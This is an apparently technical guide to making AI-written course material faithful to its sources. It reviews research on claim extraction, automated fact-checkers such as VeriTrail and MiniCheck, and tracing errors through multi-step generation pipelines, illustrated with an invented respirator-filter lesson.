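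On 20 datasheets, 98.8% of the extracted specifications were faithful, compared with 76.1% when a model processed a whole datasheet in one request. The system also processes each datasheet in small pieces and keeps every table whole, so the instructions account for only part of the gain. Datasheets are simpler than lessons, but the record format suits a course well. The record for A-0214 would hold the value 8, the unit hours, the limit "up to" and the condition "in dry dust". A later step could then lose the condition only if someone gave an instruction to delete it.

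*CourseBlueprint* (Islam, Manik and Wang, 2026) applies some of these ideas to teaching. It generates videos from the slides and transcripts of a university course on biomedical imaging. The model stores each piece of narration with the numbers of the slides it cites. If a search finds a sufficiently similar slide, a program puts the instructor's original into the video instead of having a model draw a new one. On one topic, this raised the share of original slides in the video from 0 of 9 to 9 of 10.

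An original slide can't contain a new error, but it may not match what the narrator is saying. Each piece of narration is 150 to 220 words long, so the stored numbers narrow the search for a source but don't link the source to a particular claim. The system can also split the narration into claims, check them and remove those without support, but Islam and colleagues switched this step off in their tests to save money. Their results therefore don't show how faithful the narration was.

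### Withholding text when the evidence is thin

Sometimes an AI system should not write a draft at all. *TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) writes quiz questions in Bangla for science teachers in Bangladesh, using the national grade 8 textbook. It is designed so that it can decline to write.

A teacher asks for questions on a topic. The system turns away requests that have nothing to do with science and asks for details if a request is vague. It then searches the textbook both by meaning and by exact words, adds surrounding context to the passages it finds, and removes duplicates. Before any writing begins, it calculates how much of the request the passages cover:

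coverage = requested concepts found in the passages ÷ all requested concepts

If coverage is below a set threshold, the system writes nothing and prompts for a more specific request. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini writes multiple-choice questions or "creative questions", each with a short story and four tasks. A checking step scores each item for support, relevance and the risk of invented content. If an item misses a threshold, the system adds a warning with reasons but doesn't edit or delete the item. The teacher sees the item, the passages and any warning, and decides what to do with the item.

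In a test with 16 clear requests, the system withheld questions for two. Without the coverage rule, it gave questions for all 16, but average coverage fell from 0.72 to 0.65. When it searched only by meaning, it withheld questions for five, which suggests that matching exact terms matters when searching a textbook. Faria and colleagues had no list of requests that should be refused, so it is unclear whether the two refusals were right.

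Faithfulness rose from 0.68 with plain retrieval to 0.96 with the full system. GPT-4.1 gave these scores using RAGAS, a standard set of automatic measures. Three science teachers also rated the questions without knowing which version had produced them. They rated curriculum fit, realism of the stories, fluency and overall usefulness, but did not count unsupported claims. Their average rating for overall usefulness rose from 2.0 to 4.8 out of 5.

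Faithfulness fell from 0.96 to 0.79 without the checking step, which is puzzling because that step changes no text, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. In one place it describes the published collection of questions as containing the items that passed the check. If the scores also came only from such items, part of the gain would reflect selection rather than better writing. The paper also reports a manual audit of all 55 stories and 15 of the 143 multiple-choice questions, which found no factual errors. Finding no errors in 15 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%.

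Declining to write is still worth copying, especially since models often write about subjects that their documents don't cover. But the coverage formula counts concepts rather than answers. If a course outline includes "filter life in humid air", the system would go ahead because report B covers the concept, even though no document gives a safe time. A better rule would require a passage that answers each question in the outline. The system must also follow this rule when there are gaps to fill. When TeachMateGPT's questions fail its format checks, it can relax the checks or fill in the missing items anyway, and Faria and colleagues acknowledge that such items may be weaker.

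### Damage from repeated editing

A draft with perfect citations can still deteriorate when a model simplifies it, makes its terms consistent and reorders its sections. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this with pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into one file per type of expense and then merges the files again. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference from it counts as damage.

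They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and program code, with up to 20 edits in a row. Software compared each result with the original and gave a score out of 100. These are the scores of the three best models, along with the share of runs in which some pair of edits had cost at least 10 points:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 6 edits | After 20 edits | Large failure within 6 edits |
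|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 91 | 81 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 87 | 73 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 85 | 72 | 30% |

After 20 edits, these three had lost an average of about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Most of the damage came from a few large failures rather than many small ones. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly changed it, which is harder to notice. The damage was worse in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000.

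A lesson that goes through summaries, notes, a draft and simplification has about as many steps as the six-edit column, but the scores don't apply directly to lessons. Few lessons involve edits as drastic as splitting and merging accounts, which was among the hardest kinds of edit in the study. The models tested also date from early 2026 or before. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored only 15 after 20 edits, so progress has been fast and newer models may well do better.

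If most edits are harmless but a few are disastrous, a producer who checks only some of the edited lessons may miss one that has lost a section. Software should therefore compare every lesson before and after every edit and list each number, condition and citation that has changed.

Editing less is also safer. If a lesson needs a different reading level, the model can rewrite it from the stored passages instead of revising the latest version. For small changes, the model can propose a replacement for one sentence and let a program insert it, leaving the other 99 claims unchanged. The program has to enforce this. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse than without them, partly because they still tended to write out files directly instead of using the tools.

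### The filter sentence again

Selecting first, with a program in charge of the references, the system can now redraft "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]." These are the steps:

| Step | Result | Check by software |
|---|---|---|
| Select passages on filter life | A-0214: "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." | The passage matches the stored text |
| Look up conflicts | Conflict 1 is open, so the software adds B-0037: "In humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours." | Every passage in the conflict is present |
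| Plan | One sentence for each passage, next to each other | Neither passage appears without the other |
| Write | Two sentences with passage numbers | Each number of hours appears with its condition |
| Print references | Manual A, fourth edition; test report B, first version | Both passage numbers are in the register |

The new draft reads:

> According to the manufacturer, type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [A-0214]. In a laboratory test in humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours [B-0037].

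Each sentence has its own citation, so a reviewer can check the sentence against a single passage. The qualifiers "up to", "in dry dust" and "in humid air" go on a list of protected phrases, and any edit that removes one triggers a warning. If the lesson becomes a podcast, the passage numbers stay in the script even though the listener never hears them.

The draft gives no safe time for humid air because conflict 1 is still unresolved. A model asked to make the lesson more helpful would probably add one, so the software puts a placeholder after the two sentences: "Safe time in humid air: not in the sources, see conflict 1." The lesson can't go out until the subject reviewer replaces the placeholder.

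## Checking each claim against its cited passage

The passage numbers in a draft show which passage each claim cites, but not whether the passage supports the claim. An expert would need about 100 hours to check all 1,200 claims in the invented course. An automatic checker is much faster, but it misses some unsupported claims and rejects some supported ones.

### From sentence to verdict

Suppose "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours" has slipped into a lesson after all, with a citation to passage B-0037. The check runs as follows:

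| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into claims | One claim |
| 2. Restore the context | "Type P filters protect [the wearer] for 8 hours." Nothing nearby limits this to dry dust |
| 3. Fetch the cited passage | B-0037: "In humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours." |
| 4. Test support | The passage doesn't mention 8 hours, and a failure after 5 hours contradicts an unconditional 8 |
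| 5. Return a verdict and the deciding sentence | Not fully supported (contradicted), because of B-0037 |

As with citations in a draft, the model should return only the number of the passage that decided the verdict, and software should print the text. When a claim fails, the model should also give the reason, which in this case is "contradicted".

The first two steps are harder than they look. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, uses a language model for both. It reads each sentence with its neighbours and removes anything nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguous wording, such as a "they" that could mean filters or masks. If the surrounding text settles the meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. Finally,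 it splits the sentence into claims and puts implied context in square brackets, so "They fail after 5 hours" might become "Type P filters fail after 5 hours [in humid air]".

In a test on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, a model judged that 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the text. The claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable details, so about one detail in eight would go unchecked. Software should list the sentences that produced no claims, and a person should read them.

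Many of those sentences will be instructions, which may be the most important part of a safety lesson. Claimify treats a recommendation as unverifiable, so it would probably drop "Never wash a filter." The producer can have the model rewrite each instruction as a claim about the source, such as "Manual A forbids washing filters."

Without context, a claim may be impossible to check. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the example of an older tool that extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without saying whose credits they were. But a model that adds context can also correct an error in the claim. If it adds "in dry dust" to the filter claim because that makes the claim true, the claim may pass the check even though the lesson still omits the condition. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the model to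 copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong or contradict each other. Its system extracts at most ten claims from a text, so a lesson with 100 claims would have to be split into small pieces.

How a checker turns evidence into a verdict also matters. Talaver and Vakaliuk, in *A model for improving the accuracy of educational content*, describe a checker for teaching material that searches Google, Wikipedia and stored documents. It labels each piece of evidence as supporting, contradicting or neutral, and weights it by the credibility of its source. When the evidence is mixed, it proposes a correction only if the contradicting share reaches 60%.

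This would work badly for the invented course. A claim with no evidence would go unflagged. If the model loosely counted manual A as support and gave A and B equal credibility, the contradicting share for the filter sentence would be 50%, which is too low. Including documents F and K, which copy their figures from A, would reduce it to 25%.

### How much to put in one claim

"Replace filters that are torn or wet" contains two claims. A checker that tests them together may accept both when the cited passage covers only torn filters. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this to be a recurring error when multi-part claims were not split.

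Splitting claims doesn't reliably help, though. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialized checkers, while multiplying time and cost by two to four. *Decomposition Dilemmas*, by Hu, Long and Wang, also describes inconsistent effects, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that they vary with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

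In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They took 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that settled it. A small model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the whole claims with different kinds of help. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker accepts bad claims or rejects good ones.

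| Material given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Parts without verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.55 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.60 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

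The best score required correct verdicts on the parts, which reveal much of the answer. The last two rows appear to come from a smaller test set, so they are best compared with each other. They suggest that splitting a claim is risky when every part comes with the same body of evidence. In a course, each claim already cites a short numbered passage, which should reduce this risk.

Splitting claims can also go too far. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's plastic bag ban could eventually yield "California exists". More seriously, a split could separate "up to 8 hours" from "in dry dust". A sensible rule for the course is to separate facts that could be true or false independently, but keep every number with its limits and conditions.

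### Small checkers and large ones

A producer can use a large general model as the checker or a small one trained for the task. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general models with MiniCheck, a small trained checker, on examples from 14 existing tests. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for MiniCheck, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions, and ClearCheck, a small checker that the researchers trained on claims requiring several steps of reasoning.

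| Material | MiniCheck | ClearCheck | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly summaries and answers | 82.0 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| Scientific claims | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Complex formats, such as financial tables | 59.3 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| Claims that need several reasoning steps | 74.9 | 81.0 | 85.3 |

A small checker is adequate for plain sentences but much weaker on tables and combined evidence. Adding worked examples improved 11 of the 12 general models, so a producer should include examples from the course, such as a claim that fails because it omits "up to".

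Paying more for a general model may not help. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report on 25 topics. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest model and had the highest F1 for factual support, 0.75 against 0.65, but the margins of error overlapped for all eight models.

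The models rejected about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, but they also rejected 18 to 47% of the citations that did support their claims. At those rates, a course with 1,080 sound claims and 120 unsupported ones would produce roughly 200 to 510 false alarms. Real lessons should produce fewer false alarms, since only 18% of the citations in this test supported their claims and the report was designed to be difficult.

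### When the right answer is unclear

The test sets used to evaluate checkers also contain errors. Seo, Han and colleagues hand-checked 344 of their 1,749 examples, choosing those where a model's verdict differed from the existing label and three model judges approved the model's reasoning. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, together about 16% of the whole set. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, although less than a point separated fourth place from sixth.

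The correction may have favoured general models, because the researchers looked for mistakes only where such models disagreed with the labels. They left those models out of the ranking, but similar ones may share their judgments. Still, a lead of a point or two on a published test is a poor reason to choose a checker.

Some examples were ambiguous because of numbers, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. Others depended on outside knowledge or on a word with two meanings. Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. The producer should write down the rules for borderline cases before checking begins. In the invented course, a missing condition should always count as a failure, but writing "eight hours" for "8 hours" should not.

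Automated checkers also vary in how often they agree with people. Seo and colleagues' checker for web citations scored 0.79 to 0.88 on its five tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with two annotators on 80 to 95% of claims, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88% of a shared sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement.

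*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found weaker agreement. Fifteen researchers judged 80 claims from AI-written reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Agreement rose to 75% without the reports from one system, whose claims the researchers often found confusing.

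Hwang and colleagues' checker was too lenient, while most of Leung and colleagues' were too strict. *Verify with Caution* (2025) also found that checkers' errors in estimating accuracy vary from one AI writing system to another, so no single correction will fix the results. A producer has to test the checker on the course itself. The subject reviewer could judge 100 claims before seeing the checker's verdicts. Only about ten of these might be unsupported, so the producer should add several dozen deliberate errors, such as real claims with a condition removed.

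### Flags and misses on 1,200 claims

Suppose 120 of the 1,200 claims lack support and 1,080 are sound. VeriTrail, the checker by Metropolitansky and Larson, has a lenient setting that caught 70.8% of unsupported claims in a test on book summaries and passed 96.4% of sound ones. A stricter setting caught 86.5% and passed 82.8%. Applied to the course, the lenient setting gives:

caught = 0.708 × 120 ≈ 85

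false alarms = (1 − 0.964) × 1,080 ≈ 39

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 85 | 104 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 35 | 16 |
| Sound claims flagged | 39 | 186 |
| Total flags | 124 | 290 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 69% | 36% |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | 10 hours | 24 hours |

The strict setting raises 166 more flags and finds 19 more errors, which works out to about 44 minutes of review for each extra error. That time is well spent on an error about how long a filter protects someone, but hard to justify for one about the year a manual came out. A producer could use the strict setting for claims that could lead to injury if wrong and the lenient one for the rest.

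The real numbers could differ a lot. Judging from the published percentages, the book test had only 96 unsupported claims, so the 70.8% could easily be off by nine points. On a second test, with answers drawn from news articles, the lenient setting caught 55.9% of unsupported claims and the strict setting caught 89.8%. At those rates, the lenient setting would miss 53 of the 120, and the strict one would miss 12 but raise 365 flags.

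When a draft has fewer unsupported claims, each flag is also less likely to point to a real error. If only 24 claims lacked support, the lenient setting would raise about 59 flags, 42 of them false alarms. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

### A second pass over the flags

One way to reduce false alarms is to have another model re-examine the flagged claims with more evidence. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI-written versions of 51 research papers. The writing systems tried to reconstruct the full text of each paper from a summary and the original tables, figures and references.

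GPT-5.4 then divided each reconstruction into claims and compared them with the original paper. It labeled each claim as supported, contradictory or neutral (reasonable but absent from the original). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the contradictory claims. It could open the original's text, code, figures and tables, and could withdraw the "contradictory" label. The researchers checked 97 of the serious contradictions that remained and found 96% were real.

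This is a much better rate than either setting in the table above, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the second pass covered only contradictions, which are easier to confirm than missing support. In a lesson that should contain only what its sources support, the neutral claims need checking too. The researchers did not measure how many errors the first pass missed. They also did not report how accurate the flags were before the second pass, so how much that pass helped is unknown.

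For the course, a second pass would work best with the strict setting. Suppose the second pass cleared 80% of the 186 false alarms but also 5% of the 104 real errors. The reviewer would then have about 136 flags to check, which is only slightly more work than with the lenient setting, and 21 errors would go unflagged instead of 35. These clearance rates are guesses, but the second pass would have to clear 19 real errors, or 18%, before as many errors went unflagged as with the lenient setting.

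### Why the author should not be the only judge

A model that misreads a passage while drafting may misread it again while checking. If it took "up to 8 hours" to mean "8 hours", it will probably fail to flag the error. A different model should therefore check the claim against the passage, without seeing the drafting model's explanation.

There is little direct evidence that models favour their own writing when they check it against sources. Leung and colleagues mention earlier research that found models favour their own answers, but it measured the general quality of the answers, not whether sources supported them. In Miyai and colleagues' test, both of the models used as judges had also written some of the papers. GPT-5.4's papers had the fewest serious contradictions, 3.0 on average against 10.4 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 may write more accurately, but it also did the first round of checking,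 and a hand check of the flagged claims can't show whether it missed its own mistakes.

There is better evidence that different judges make the same mistakes. In 68 of the 344 cases that Seo, Han and colleagues examined by hand, three model judges had all approved reasoning that people then found to be wrong. All eight of Leung and colleagues' models were too strict about whether a source was relevant. That error may have come from the instructions, which partly confused relevance with support. If so, changing the model would not have fixed it. Models from different companies can also make very similar judgments. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 93.6% of decisions.

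This limits the value of a second checker that reads every claim. If two checkers each missed 29% of errors independently, both would miss only about 10 of the 120 errors. If they missed exactly the same ones, both would miss 35. The true number is probably in between, and the producer can estimate it by running both checkers on the same deliberate errors.

### One passage or the whole source set

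The check should start with the cited passage, because the claim has to agree with the passage the learner would look up. If that passage doesn't support the claim, a search of all 30 documents can show whether another one does. For "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [B-0037]", the search would find A-0214, so the fix is to cite A-0214 instead.

Searching for relevant passages works better than giving a model the whole source set at once. In the VeriTrail book test, GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 17.7% of unsupported claims when given each entire book, while GPT-4o caught 69.8% when given the 15 most similar passages. The difference between the models may explain part of the gap, and newer models may handle long texts better.

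If a claim affects safety, it also needs a wider search for contrary evidence, even after it passes the check against its cited passage. For example, "Type P filters last up to 8 hours [A-0214]" might pass a loose check against manual A, and only the wider search would find report B. The source register lists only the conflicts that people already know about.

Some claims have to be checked against several passages together. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a company that "acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare", where one text mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third the strategy. But a checker that sees both A-0214 and B-0037 might wrongly accept "Type P filters last 5 to 8 hours, depending on humidity", because both numbers appear in the passages.

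### Errors that a claim check cannot find

Finding omissions requires starting from a list of required points and checking that the lesson includes each one. Hwang and colleagues had a model collect the important points from several reports on the same question. Five experts compared these lists with lists written by people or by a model from memory, and preferred the collected lists in 70% of the comparisons. For the course, a model could draft such a list from the 30 documents and the subject reviewer could correct it. One entry would be "Type P filters failed after 5 hours in humid air."

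Miyai and colleagues' results show why both checks are necessary. Sonnet 4.6 made over three times as many serious errors as GPT-5.4 but covered the required points better, averaging 3.86 out of 5 against 3.59. Checking claims alone would have favoured GPT-5.4's less complete papers.

Misleading emphasis is harder to detect. Both sentences in the corrected filter draft would pass the check if the lesson put the 8 hours under the heading "All-day protection" and moved the 5 hours to a footnote. The heading might not count as a claim to be checked. A person has to read the lesson as a learner would and ask what someone in a damp tunnel would conclude from it.

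The reviewer should also open the original page for any claim that rests on a table or figure, whatever the checker's result. Even o1 scored only 75 out of 100 on complex formats, and a checker that receives only text has no access to graphs or footnotes lost in extraction.

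## Tracing an error to the passage or step that caused it

When a check finds an unsupported claim, the step that caused it may have caused other errors that correcting the one sentence won't fix. If a model dropped "in dry dust" while merging its notes on filters, it may also have dropped conditions from its notes on masks. A producer who knows which step went wrong knows what else to check and what to change before the next lesson.

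### What to log

A *provenance record* is the stored path from a claim through the intermediate texts to the source passages. It depends on logs made during drafting, because a model given the same prompt again may write something different. Metropolitansky and Larson wanted to trace errors in an existing collection of book summaries, but it did not include all the intermediate summaries, so they had to generate new ones for 22 books.

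For every text that a model writes, the log should contain:

- the complete text, with a permanent number
- the numbers of all the passages and earlier texts that the model received
- the complete prompt, including any standing instructions
- the exact version of the model and its settings

A log can easily omit information needed to trace an error. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three deep research systems and had to write separate software for each one to work out what each agent had received. In one system, agents passed notes to each other as files, so the software had to find out which agent had last written each file. In another, the log did not include the full pages behind the search results, so nobody could test whether the extracts were accurate. A course producer can avoid both problems by storing the text the model received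 instead of a file name or a link. If software shortened a passage to fit the model's input, the log should contain the shortened version.

### The history of the filter sentence

Suppose that "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]" comes from a lesson that a model wrote in four generative steps: taking notes, merging them, drafting and simplifying. The log then gives this graph, in which each arrow runs from an input to the text that the model wrote from it:

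```
A-0214 --> N1 --+
                +--> M1 --> D1 --> L1
B-0037 --> N2 --+
```

| Text | Written in which step | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A-0214 | Source passage | "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." |
| B-0037 | Source passage | "In humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours." |
| N1 | Notes on manual A | "Type P: up to 8 h in dry dust [A]" |
| N2 | Notes on report B | "Type P: lab test, failed after 5 h in humid air [B]" |
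| M1 | Merged notes | "Type P: 8 h, laboratory tested [A, B]" |
| D1 | Draft | "Laboratory-tested type P filters last 8 hours [B]." |
| L1 | Simplified lesson | "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]." |

Tracing the error back from the lesson shows the same 8 hours in the draft and in the merged notes (M1). The input notes differ from M1. N1 includes a limit and a condition, and N2 includes a failure after 5 hours, but M1 has none of these details. The model therefore lost them when it merged the notes. The wrong citation arose later, when the model wrote the draft and kept only B, although M1 cites both documents.

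A person can trace the error in one sentence in a few minutes. Tracing takes far longer when a lesson has dozens of flagged claims and each text has dozens of inputs, so researchers have automated it.

### VeriTrail: one claim against every level

VeriTrail, the checker by Metropolitansky and Larson, takes a graph like this one and a claim from the finished text. It works backwards in rounds:

1. Software takes the texts that the model used to write the final one, splits them into sentences and numbers each sentence.
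2. A model returns the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also writes a short summary of them. Software discards any number that it did not assign, so the stored evidence cannot contain an invented sentence, although the summary can still be wrong.
3. A model gives a verdict: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. It reads source passages in full, but for intermediate texts it reads only the summary from step 2. If step 2 found no sentences, the verdict is "not fully supported".
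4. The check moves back one level. After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it continues only with the inputs of texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it continues with the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case step 2 overlooked something.
5. The check ends when only source passages that it has already examined remain, when there is nothing left to check, or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

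That number is the difference between VeriTrail's strict and lenient settings. The strict setting stops after one such verdict and the lenient setting after three. For the filter sentence, the strict setting would run like this:

| Round | Texts checked | Verdict on "Type P filters protect [the wearer] for 8 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | Fully supported |
| 2 | M1 | Fully supported |
| 3 | N1 and N2 | Not fully supported |

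To locate the error, VeriTrail finds the texts that supplied the evidence in the last round that ended in "fully supported". The step that wrote those texts probably introduced the error. In this example, that is the merging step, because M1 contains the unconditional 8 hours and its inputs do not. If every round fails, the error arose in the last step, the simplification. If some rounds are inconclusive and none ends in "fully supported", VeriTrail gives no location.

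When a claim passes, a reviewer can use the same record to trace it from the lesson to the source sentences behind it, without searching for them. VeriTrail ignores citations, however, so it would find the lost condition but miss the wrong "[B]".

### How well VeriTrail works

Metropolitansky and Larson built two test sets. The first has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens each. A model had summarized each book in pieces, then summarized the summaries. The second has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. A system called GraphRAG had extracted people, organizations and their relationships from the articles, written reports on groups of related items, and answered from those reports. This produced over 114,000 texts per question, but the lenient setting had to check only about 1% of them.

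People judged whether the sources supported each claim, although nearly half of the book labels came from an earlier study. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker passed and the share of unsupported claims that it caught, so guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Books | News | Cost per claim (books, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, strict, with GPT-4o | 84.6% | 83.0% | $0.90, $1.22 |
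| VeriTrail, lenient, with GPT-4o | 83.6% | 76.3% | $1.20, $2.12 |
| GPT-4o with the 15 most similar passages | 76.5% | 74.0% | $0.12, $0.04 |
| A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck | 69.0% | 69.4% | Not given |
| AlignScore, a small trained checker | 67.5% | 62.7% | Not given |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the sources | 60.8% | 57.6% | $0.38, $3.37 |
| INFUSE, a small trained checker | 59.5% | 50.1% | Not given |
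| GPT-4.1 Mini with all the sources that fit | 58.2% | 61.5% | $0.06, $0.54 |

VeriTrail did best, but tracing may not be the main reason. In an experiment on part of the data, the researchers kept the backward search but chose evidence by similarity instead of having a model select sentences, and most of the advantage on the book claims disappeared. This version did better on balanced accuracy than a plain similarity search without tracing, but worse on F1, the other main measure. A producer who only wants to find errors may therefore get much of the benefit from a model that selects evidence sentences carefully. Tracing is worth the extra work because it also shows where an error arose.

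With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail cost $0.09 to $0.14 per claim and still beat the other checkers. At that rate, checking the 1,200 claims in the invented course would cost $108 to $168. But with GPT-4o and the lenient setting, VeriTrail's cost on news was close to the $2.41 per claim that the researchers spent on human annotation.

VeriTrail's error locations are less certain than its verdicts, because nobody compared them with human judgments of where each error began. The researchers tested only whether different versions of VeriTrail located errors in similar places. They mostly did, but versions of one method can share a bias, and each version had on average only 24 correctly identified errors with a location for books and 32 for news.

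A wrong verdict at an intermediate step will lead the check to locate the error at the wrong step. In one case, VeriTrail rejected a true claim about Nike's sales in North America because the words "North America" were in a heading several lines above the selected sentence. If the same thing happened with a supporting sentence in M1, the check would wrongly place the error in the draft.

In both test sets, the located errors most often began in a step that condensed earlier model-written text. In the book summaries, 47% began when a model combined first-level summaries, compared with 20% in the first-level summaries and 32% in the final ones. In the news answers, 41% began in the reports on groups of related items.

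### Testing each agent against its own inputs

VeriTrail compares the final claim with every level, whereas Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare each agent's sentence only with what that agent received. They assume that the inputs are right, so an agent that faithfully repeats an error in its input passes the check.

A model, GPT-5 mini, first copies every part of the inputs that supports the sentence. It then checks whether those parts have citations and whether the sentence includes those citations. A failure at any of these steps is one of four error types. In the examples below, the agent has received two notes, "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [A]" and "Replace a filter when breathing gets harder." The second note has no citation.

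| Error type | Meaning | Example of the agent's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs do not fully support the sentence | "Type P filters last 8 hours in any air [A]." |
| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support it, but a necessary part has no citation | "Replace a filter when breathing gets harder [A]." |
| Uncited output | Cited inputs support it, but the sentence has no citation | "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." |
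| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but a necessary one is missing | "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust [B]." |

A distortion counts as a hallucination, and a misattribution usually counts as insufficient citations. For text that software copied from a document, the only test is whether the extract lost context it needs.

To find where an error began, the method starts with sentences in the final report that their cited sources do not support. It checks whether the agent that wrote the report made an error. If so, the search ends. Otherwise, the method traces the supporting parts back to the agents that wrote them and repeats the check until it finds an error or reaches a source document.

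This method would give a different answer from VeriTrail's on the filter sentence. The simplification step passes because L1 repeats the draft's claim and citation. The drafting step fails for insufficient citations because M1 cites A and B, while D1 cites only B. The search ends at D1, so it never reaches the lost condition in M1. Both answers are right because two steps each introduced a fault into the sentence. A producer who uses this method should therefore repeat the search after each correction.

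To test the labels' reliability, graduate students classified 50 sentences from one system by hand. The method gave the same label in 76% of cases and picked out the same supporting sentences in 75% of the relevant cases. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of matching labels could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Errors can also add up along the path. If each step back has a 75% chance of following the right sentences, two steps have a 56% chance of both doing so.

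The method may also be too lenient about lost conditions. Its instructions to GPT-5 mini define a statement as "fully supported" if *most* of its information has support. "Type P filters last 8 hours [A]" might therefore pass, even though it omits "up to" and "in dry dust". A course producer should change the instructions so that any missing condition counts as a failure.

### Where errors begin in deep research systems

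Hirsch, Wan and colleagues applied the method to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, all open-source systems, on 20 research questions. In these systems, some agents search and summarize, others write research notes, and a main agent called the *orchestrator* assembles the final report. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that contained an error introduced at that stage:

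| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summaries of one document | None written | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several documents | 62.0% | None written | None written |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| First draft by a separate agent | None written | 61.6% | None written |
| Final report by the orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

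In AI-Q, 3.8% of single-document extracts and 62.0% of multi-document summaries failed. This comparison overstates the risk of combining documents, because copying text is safer than writing it and the extracts were checked against an easier test. The low error rates for single-document summaries are better evidence. In MS-Agent, a small model, GPT-5 nano, produced these summaries and only 0.9% contained an error, although the rate may be lower because the system passes on very short pages unchanged. Together with VeriTrail's results, this suggests that a producer should have the model take notes on one document at a time and check the merged notes most thoroughly.

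In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it had a lower error rate than the agents that wrote summaries and notes. The figure was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors.

The search works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so it attributes the problem only to the last agent that made a mistake and misses earlier mistakes in the same sentence. These figures therefore do not show that a perfect orchestrator would have removed 84.7% of the errors.

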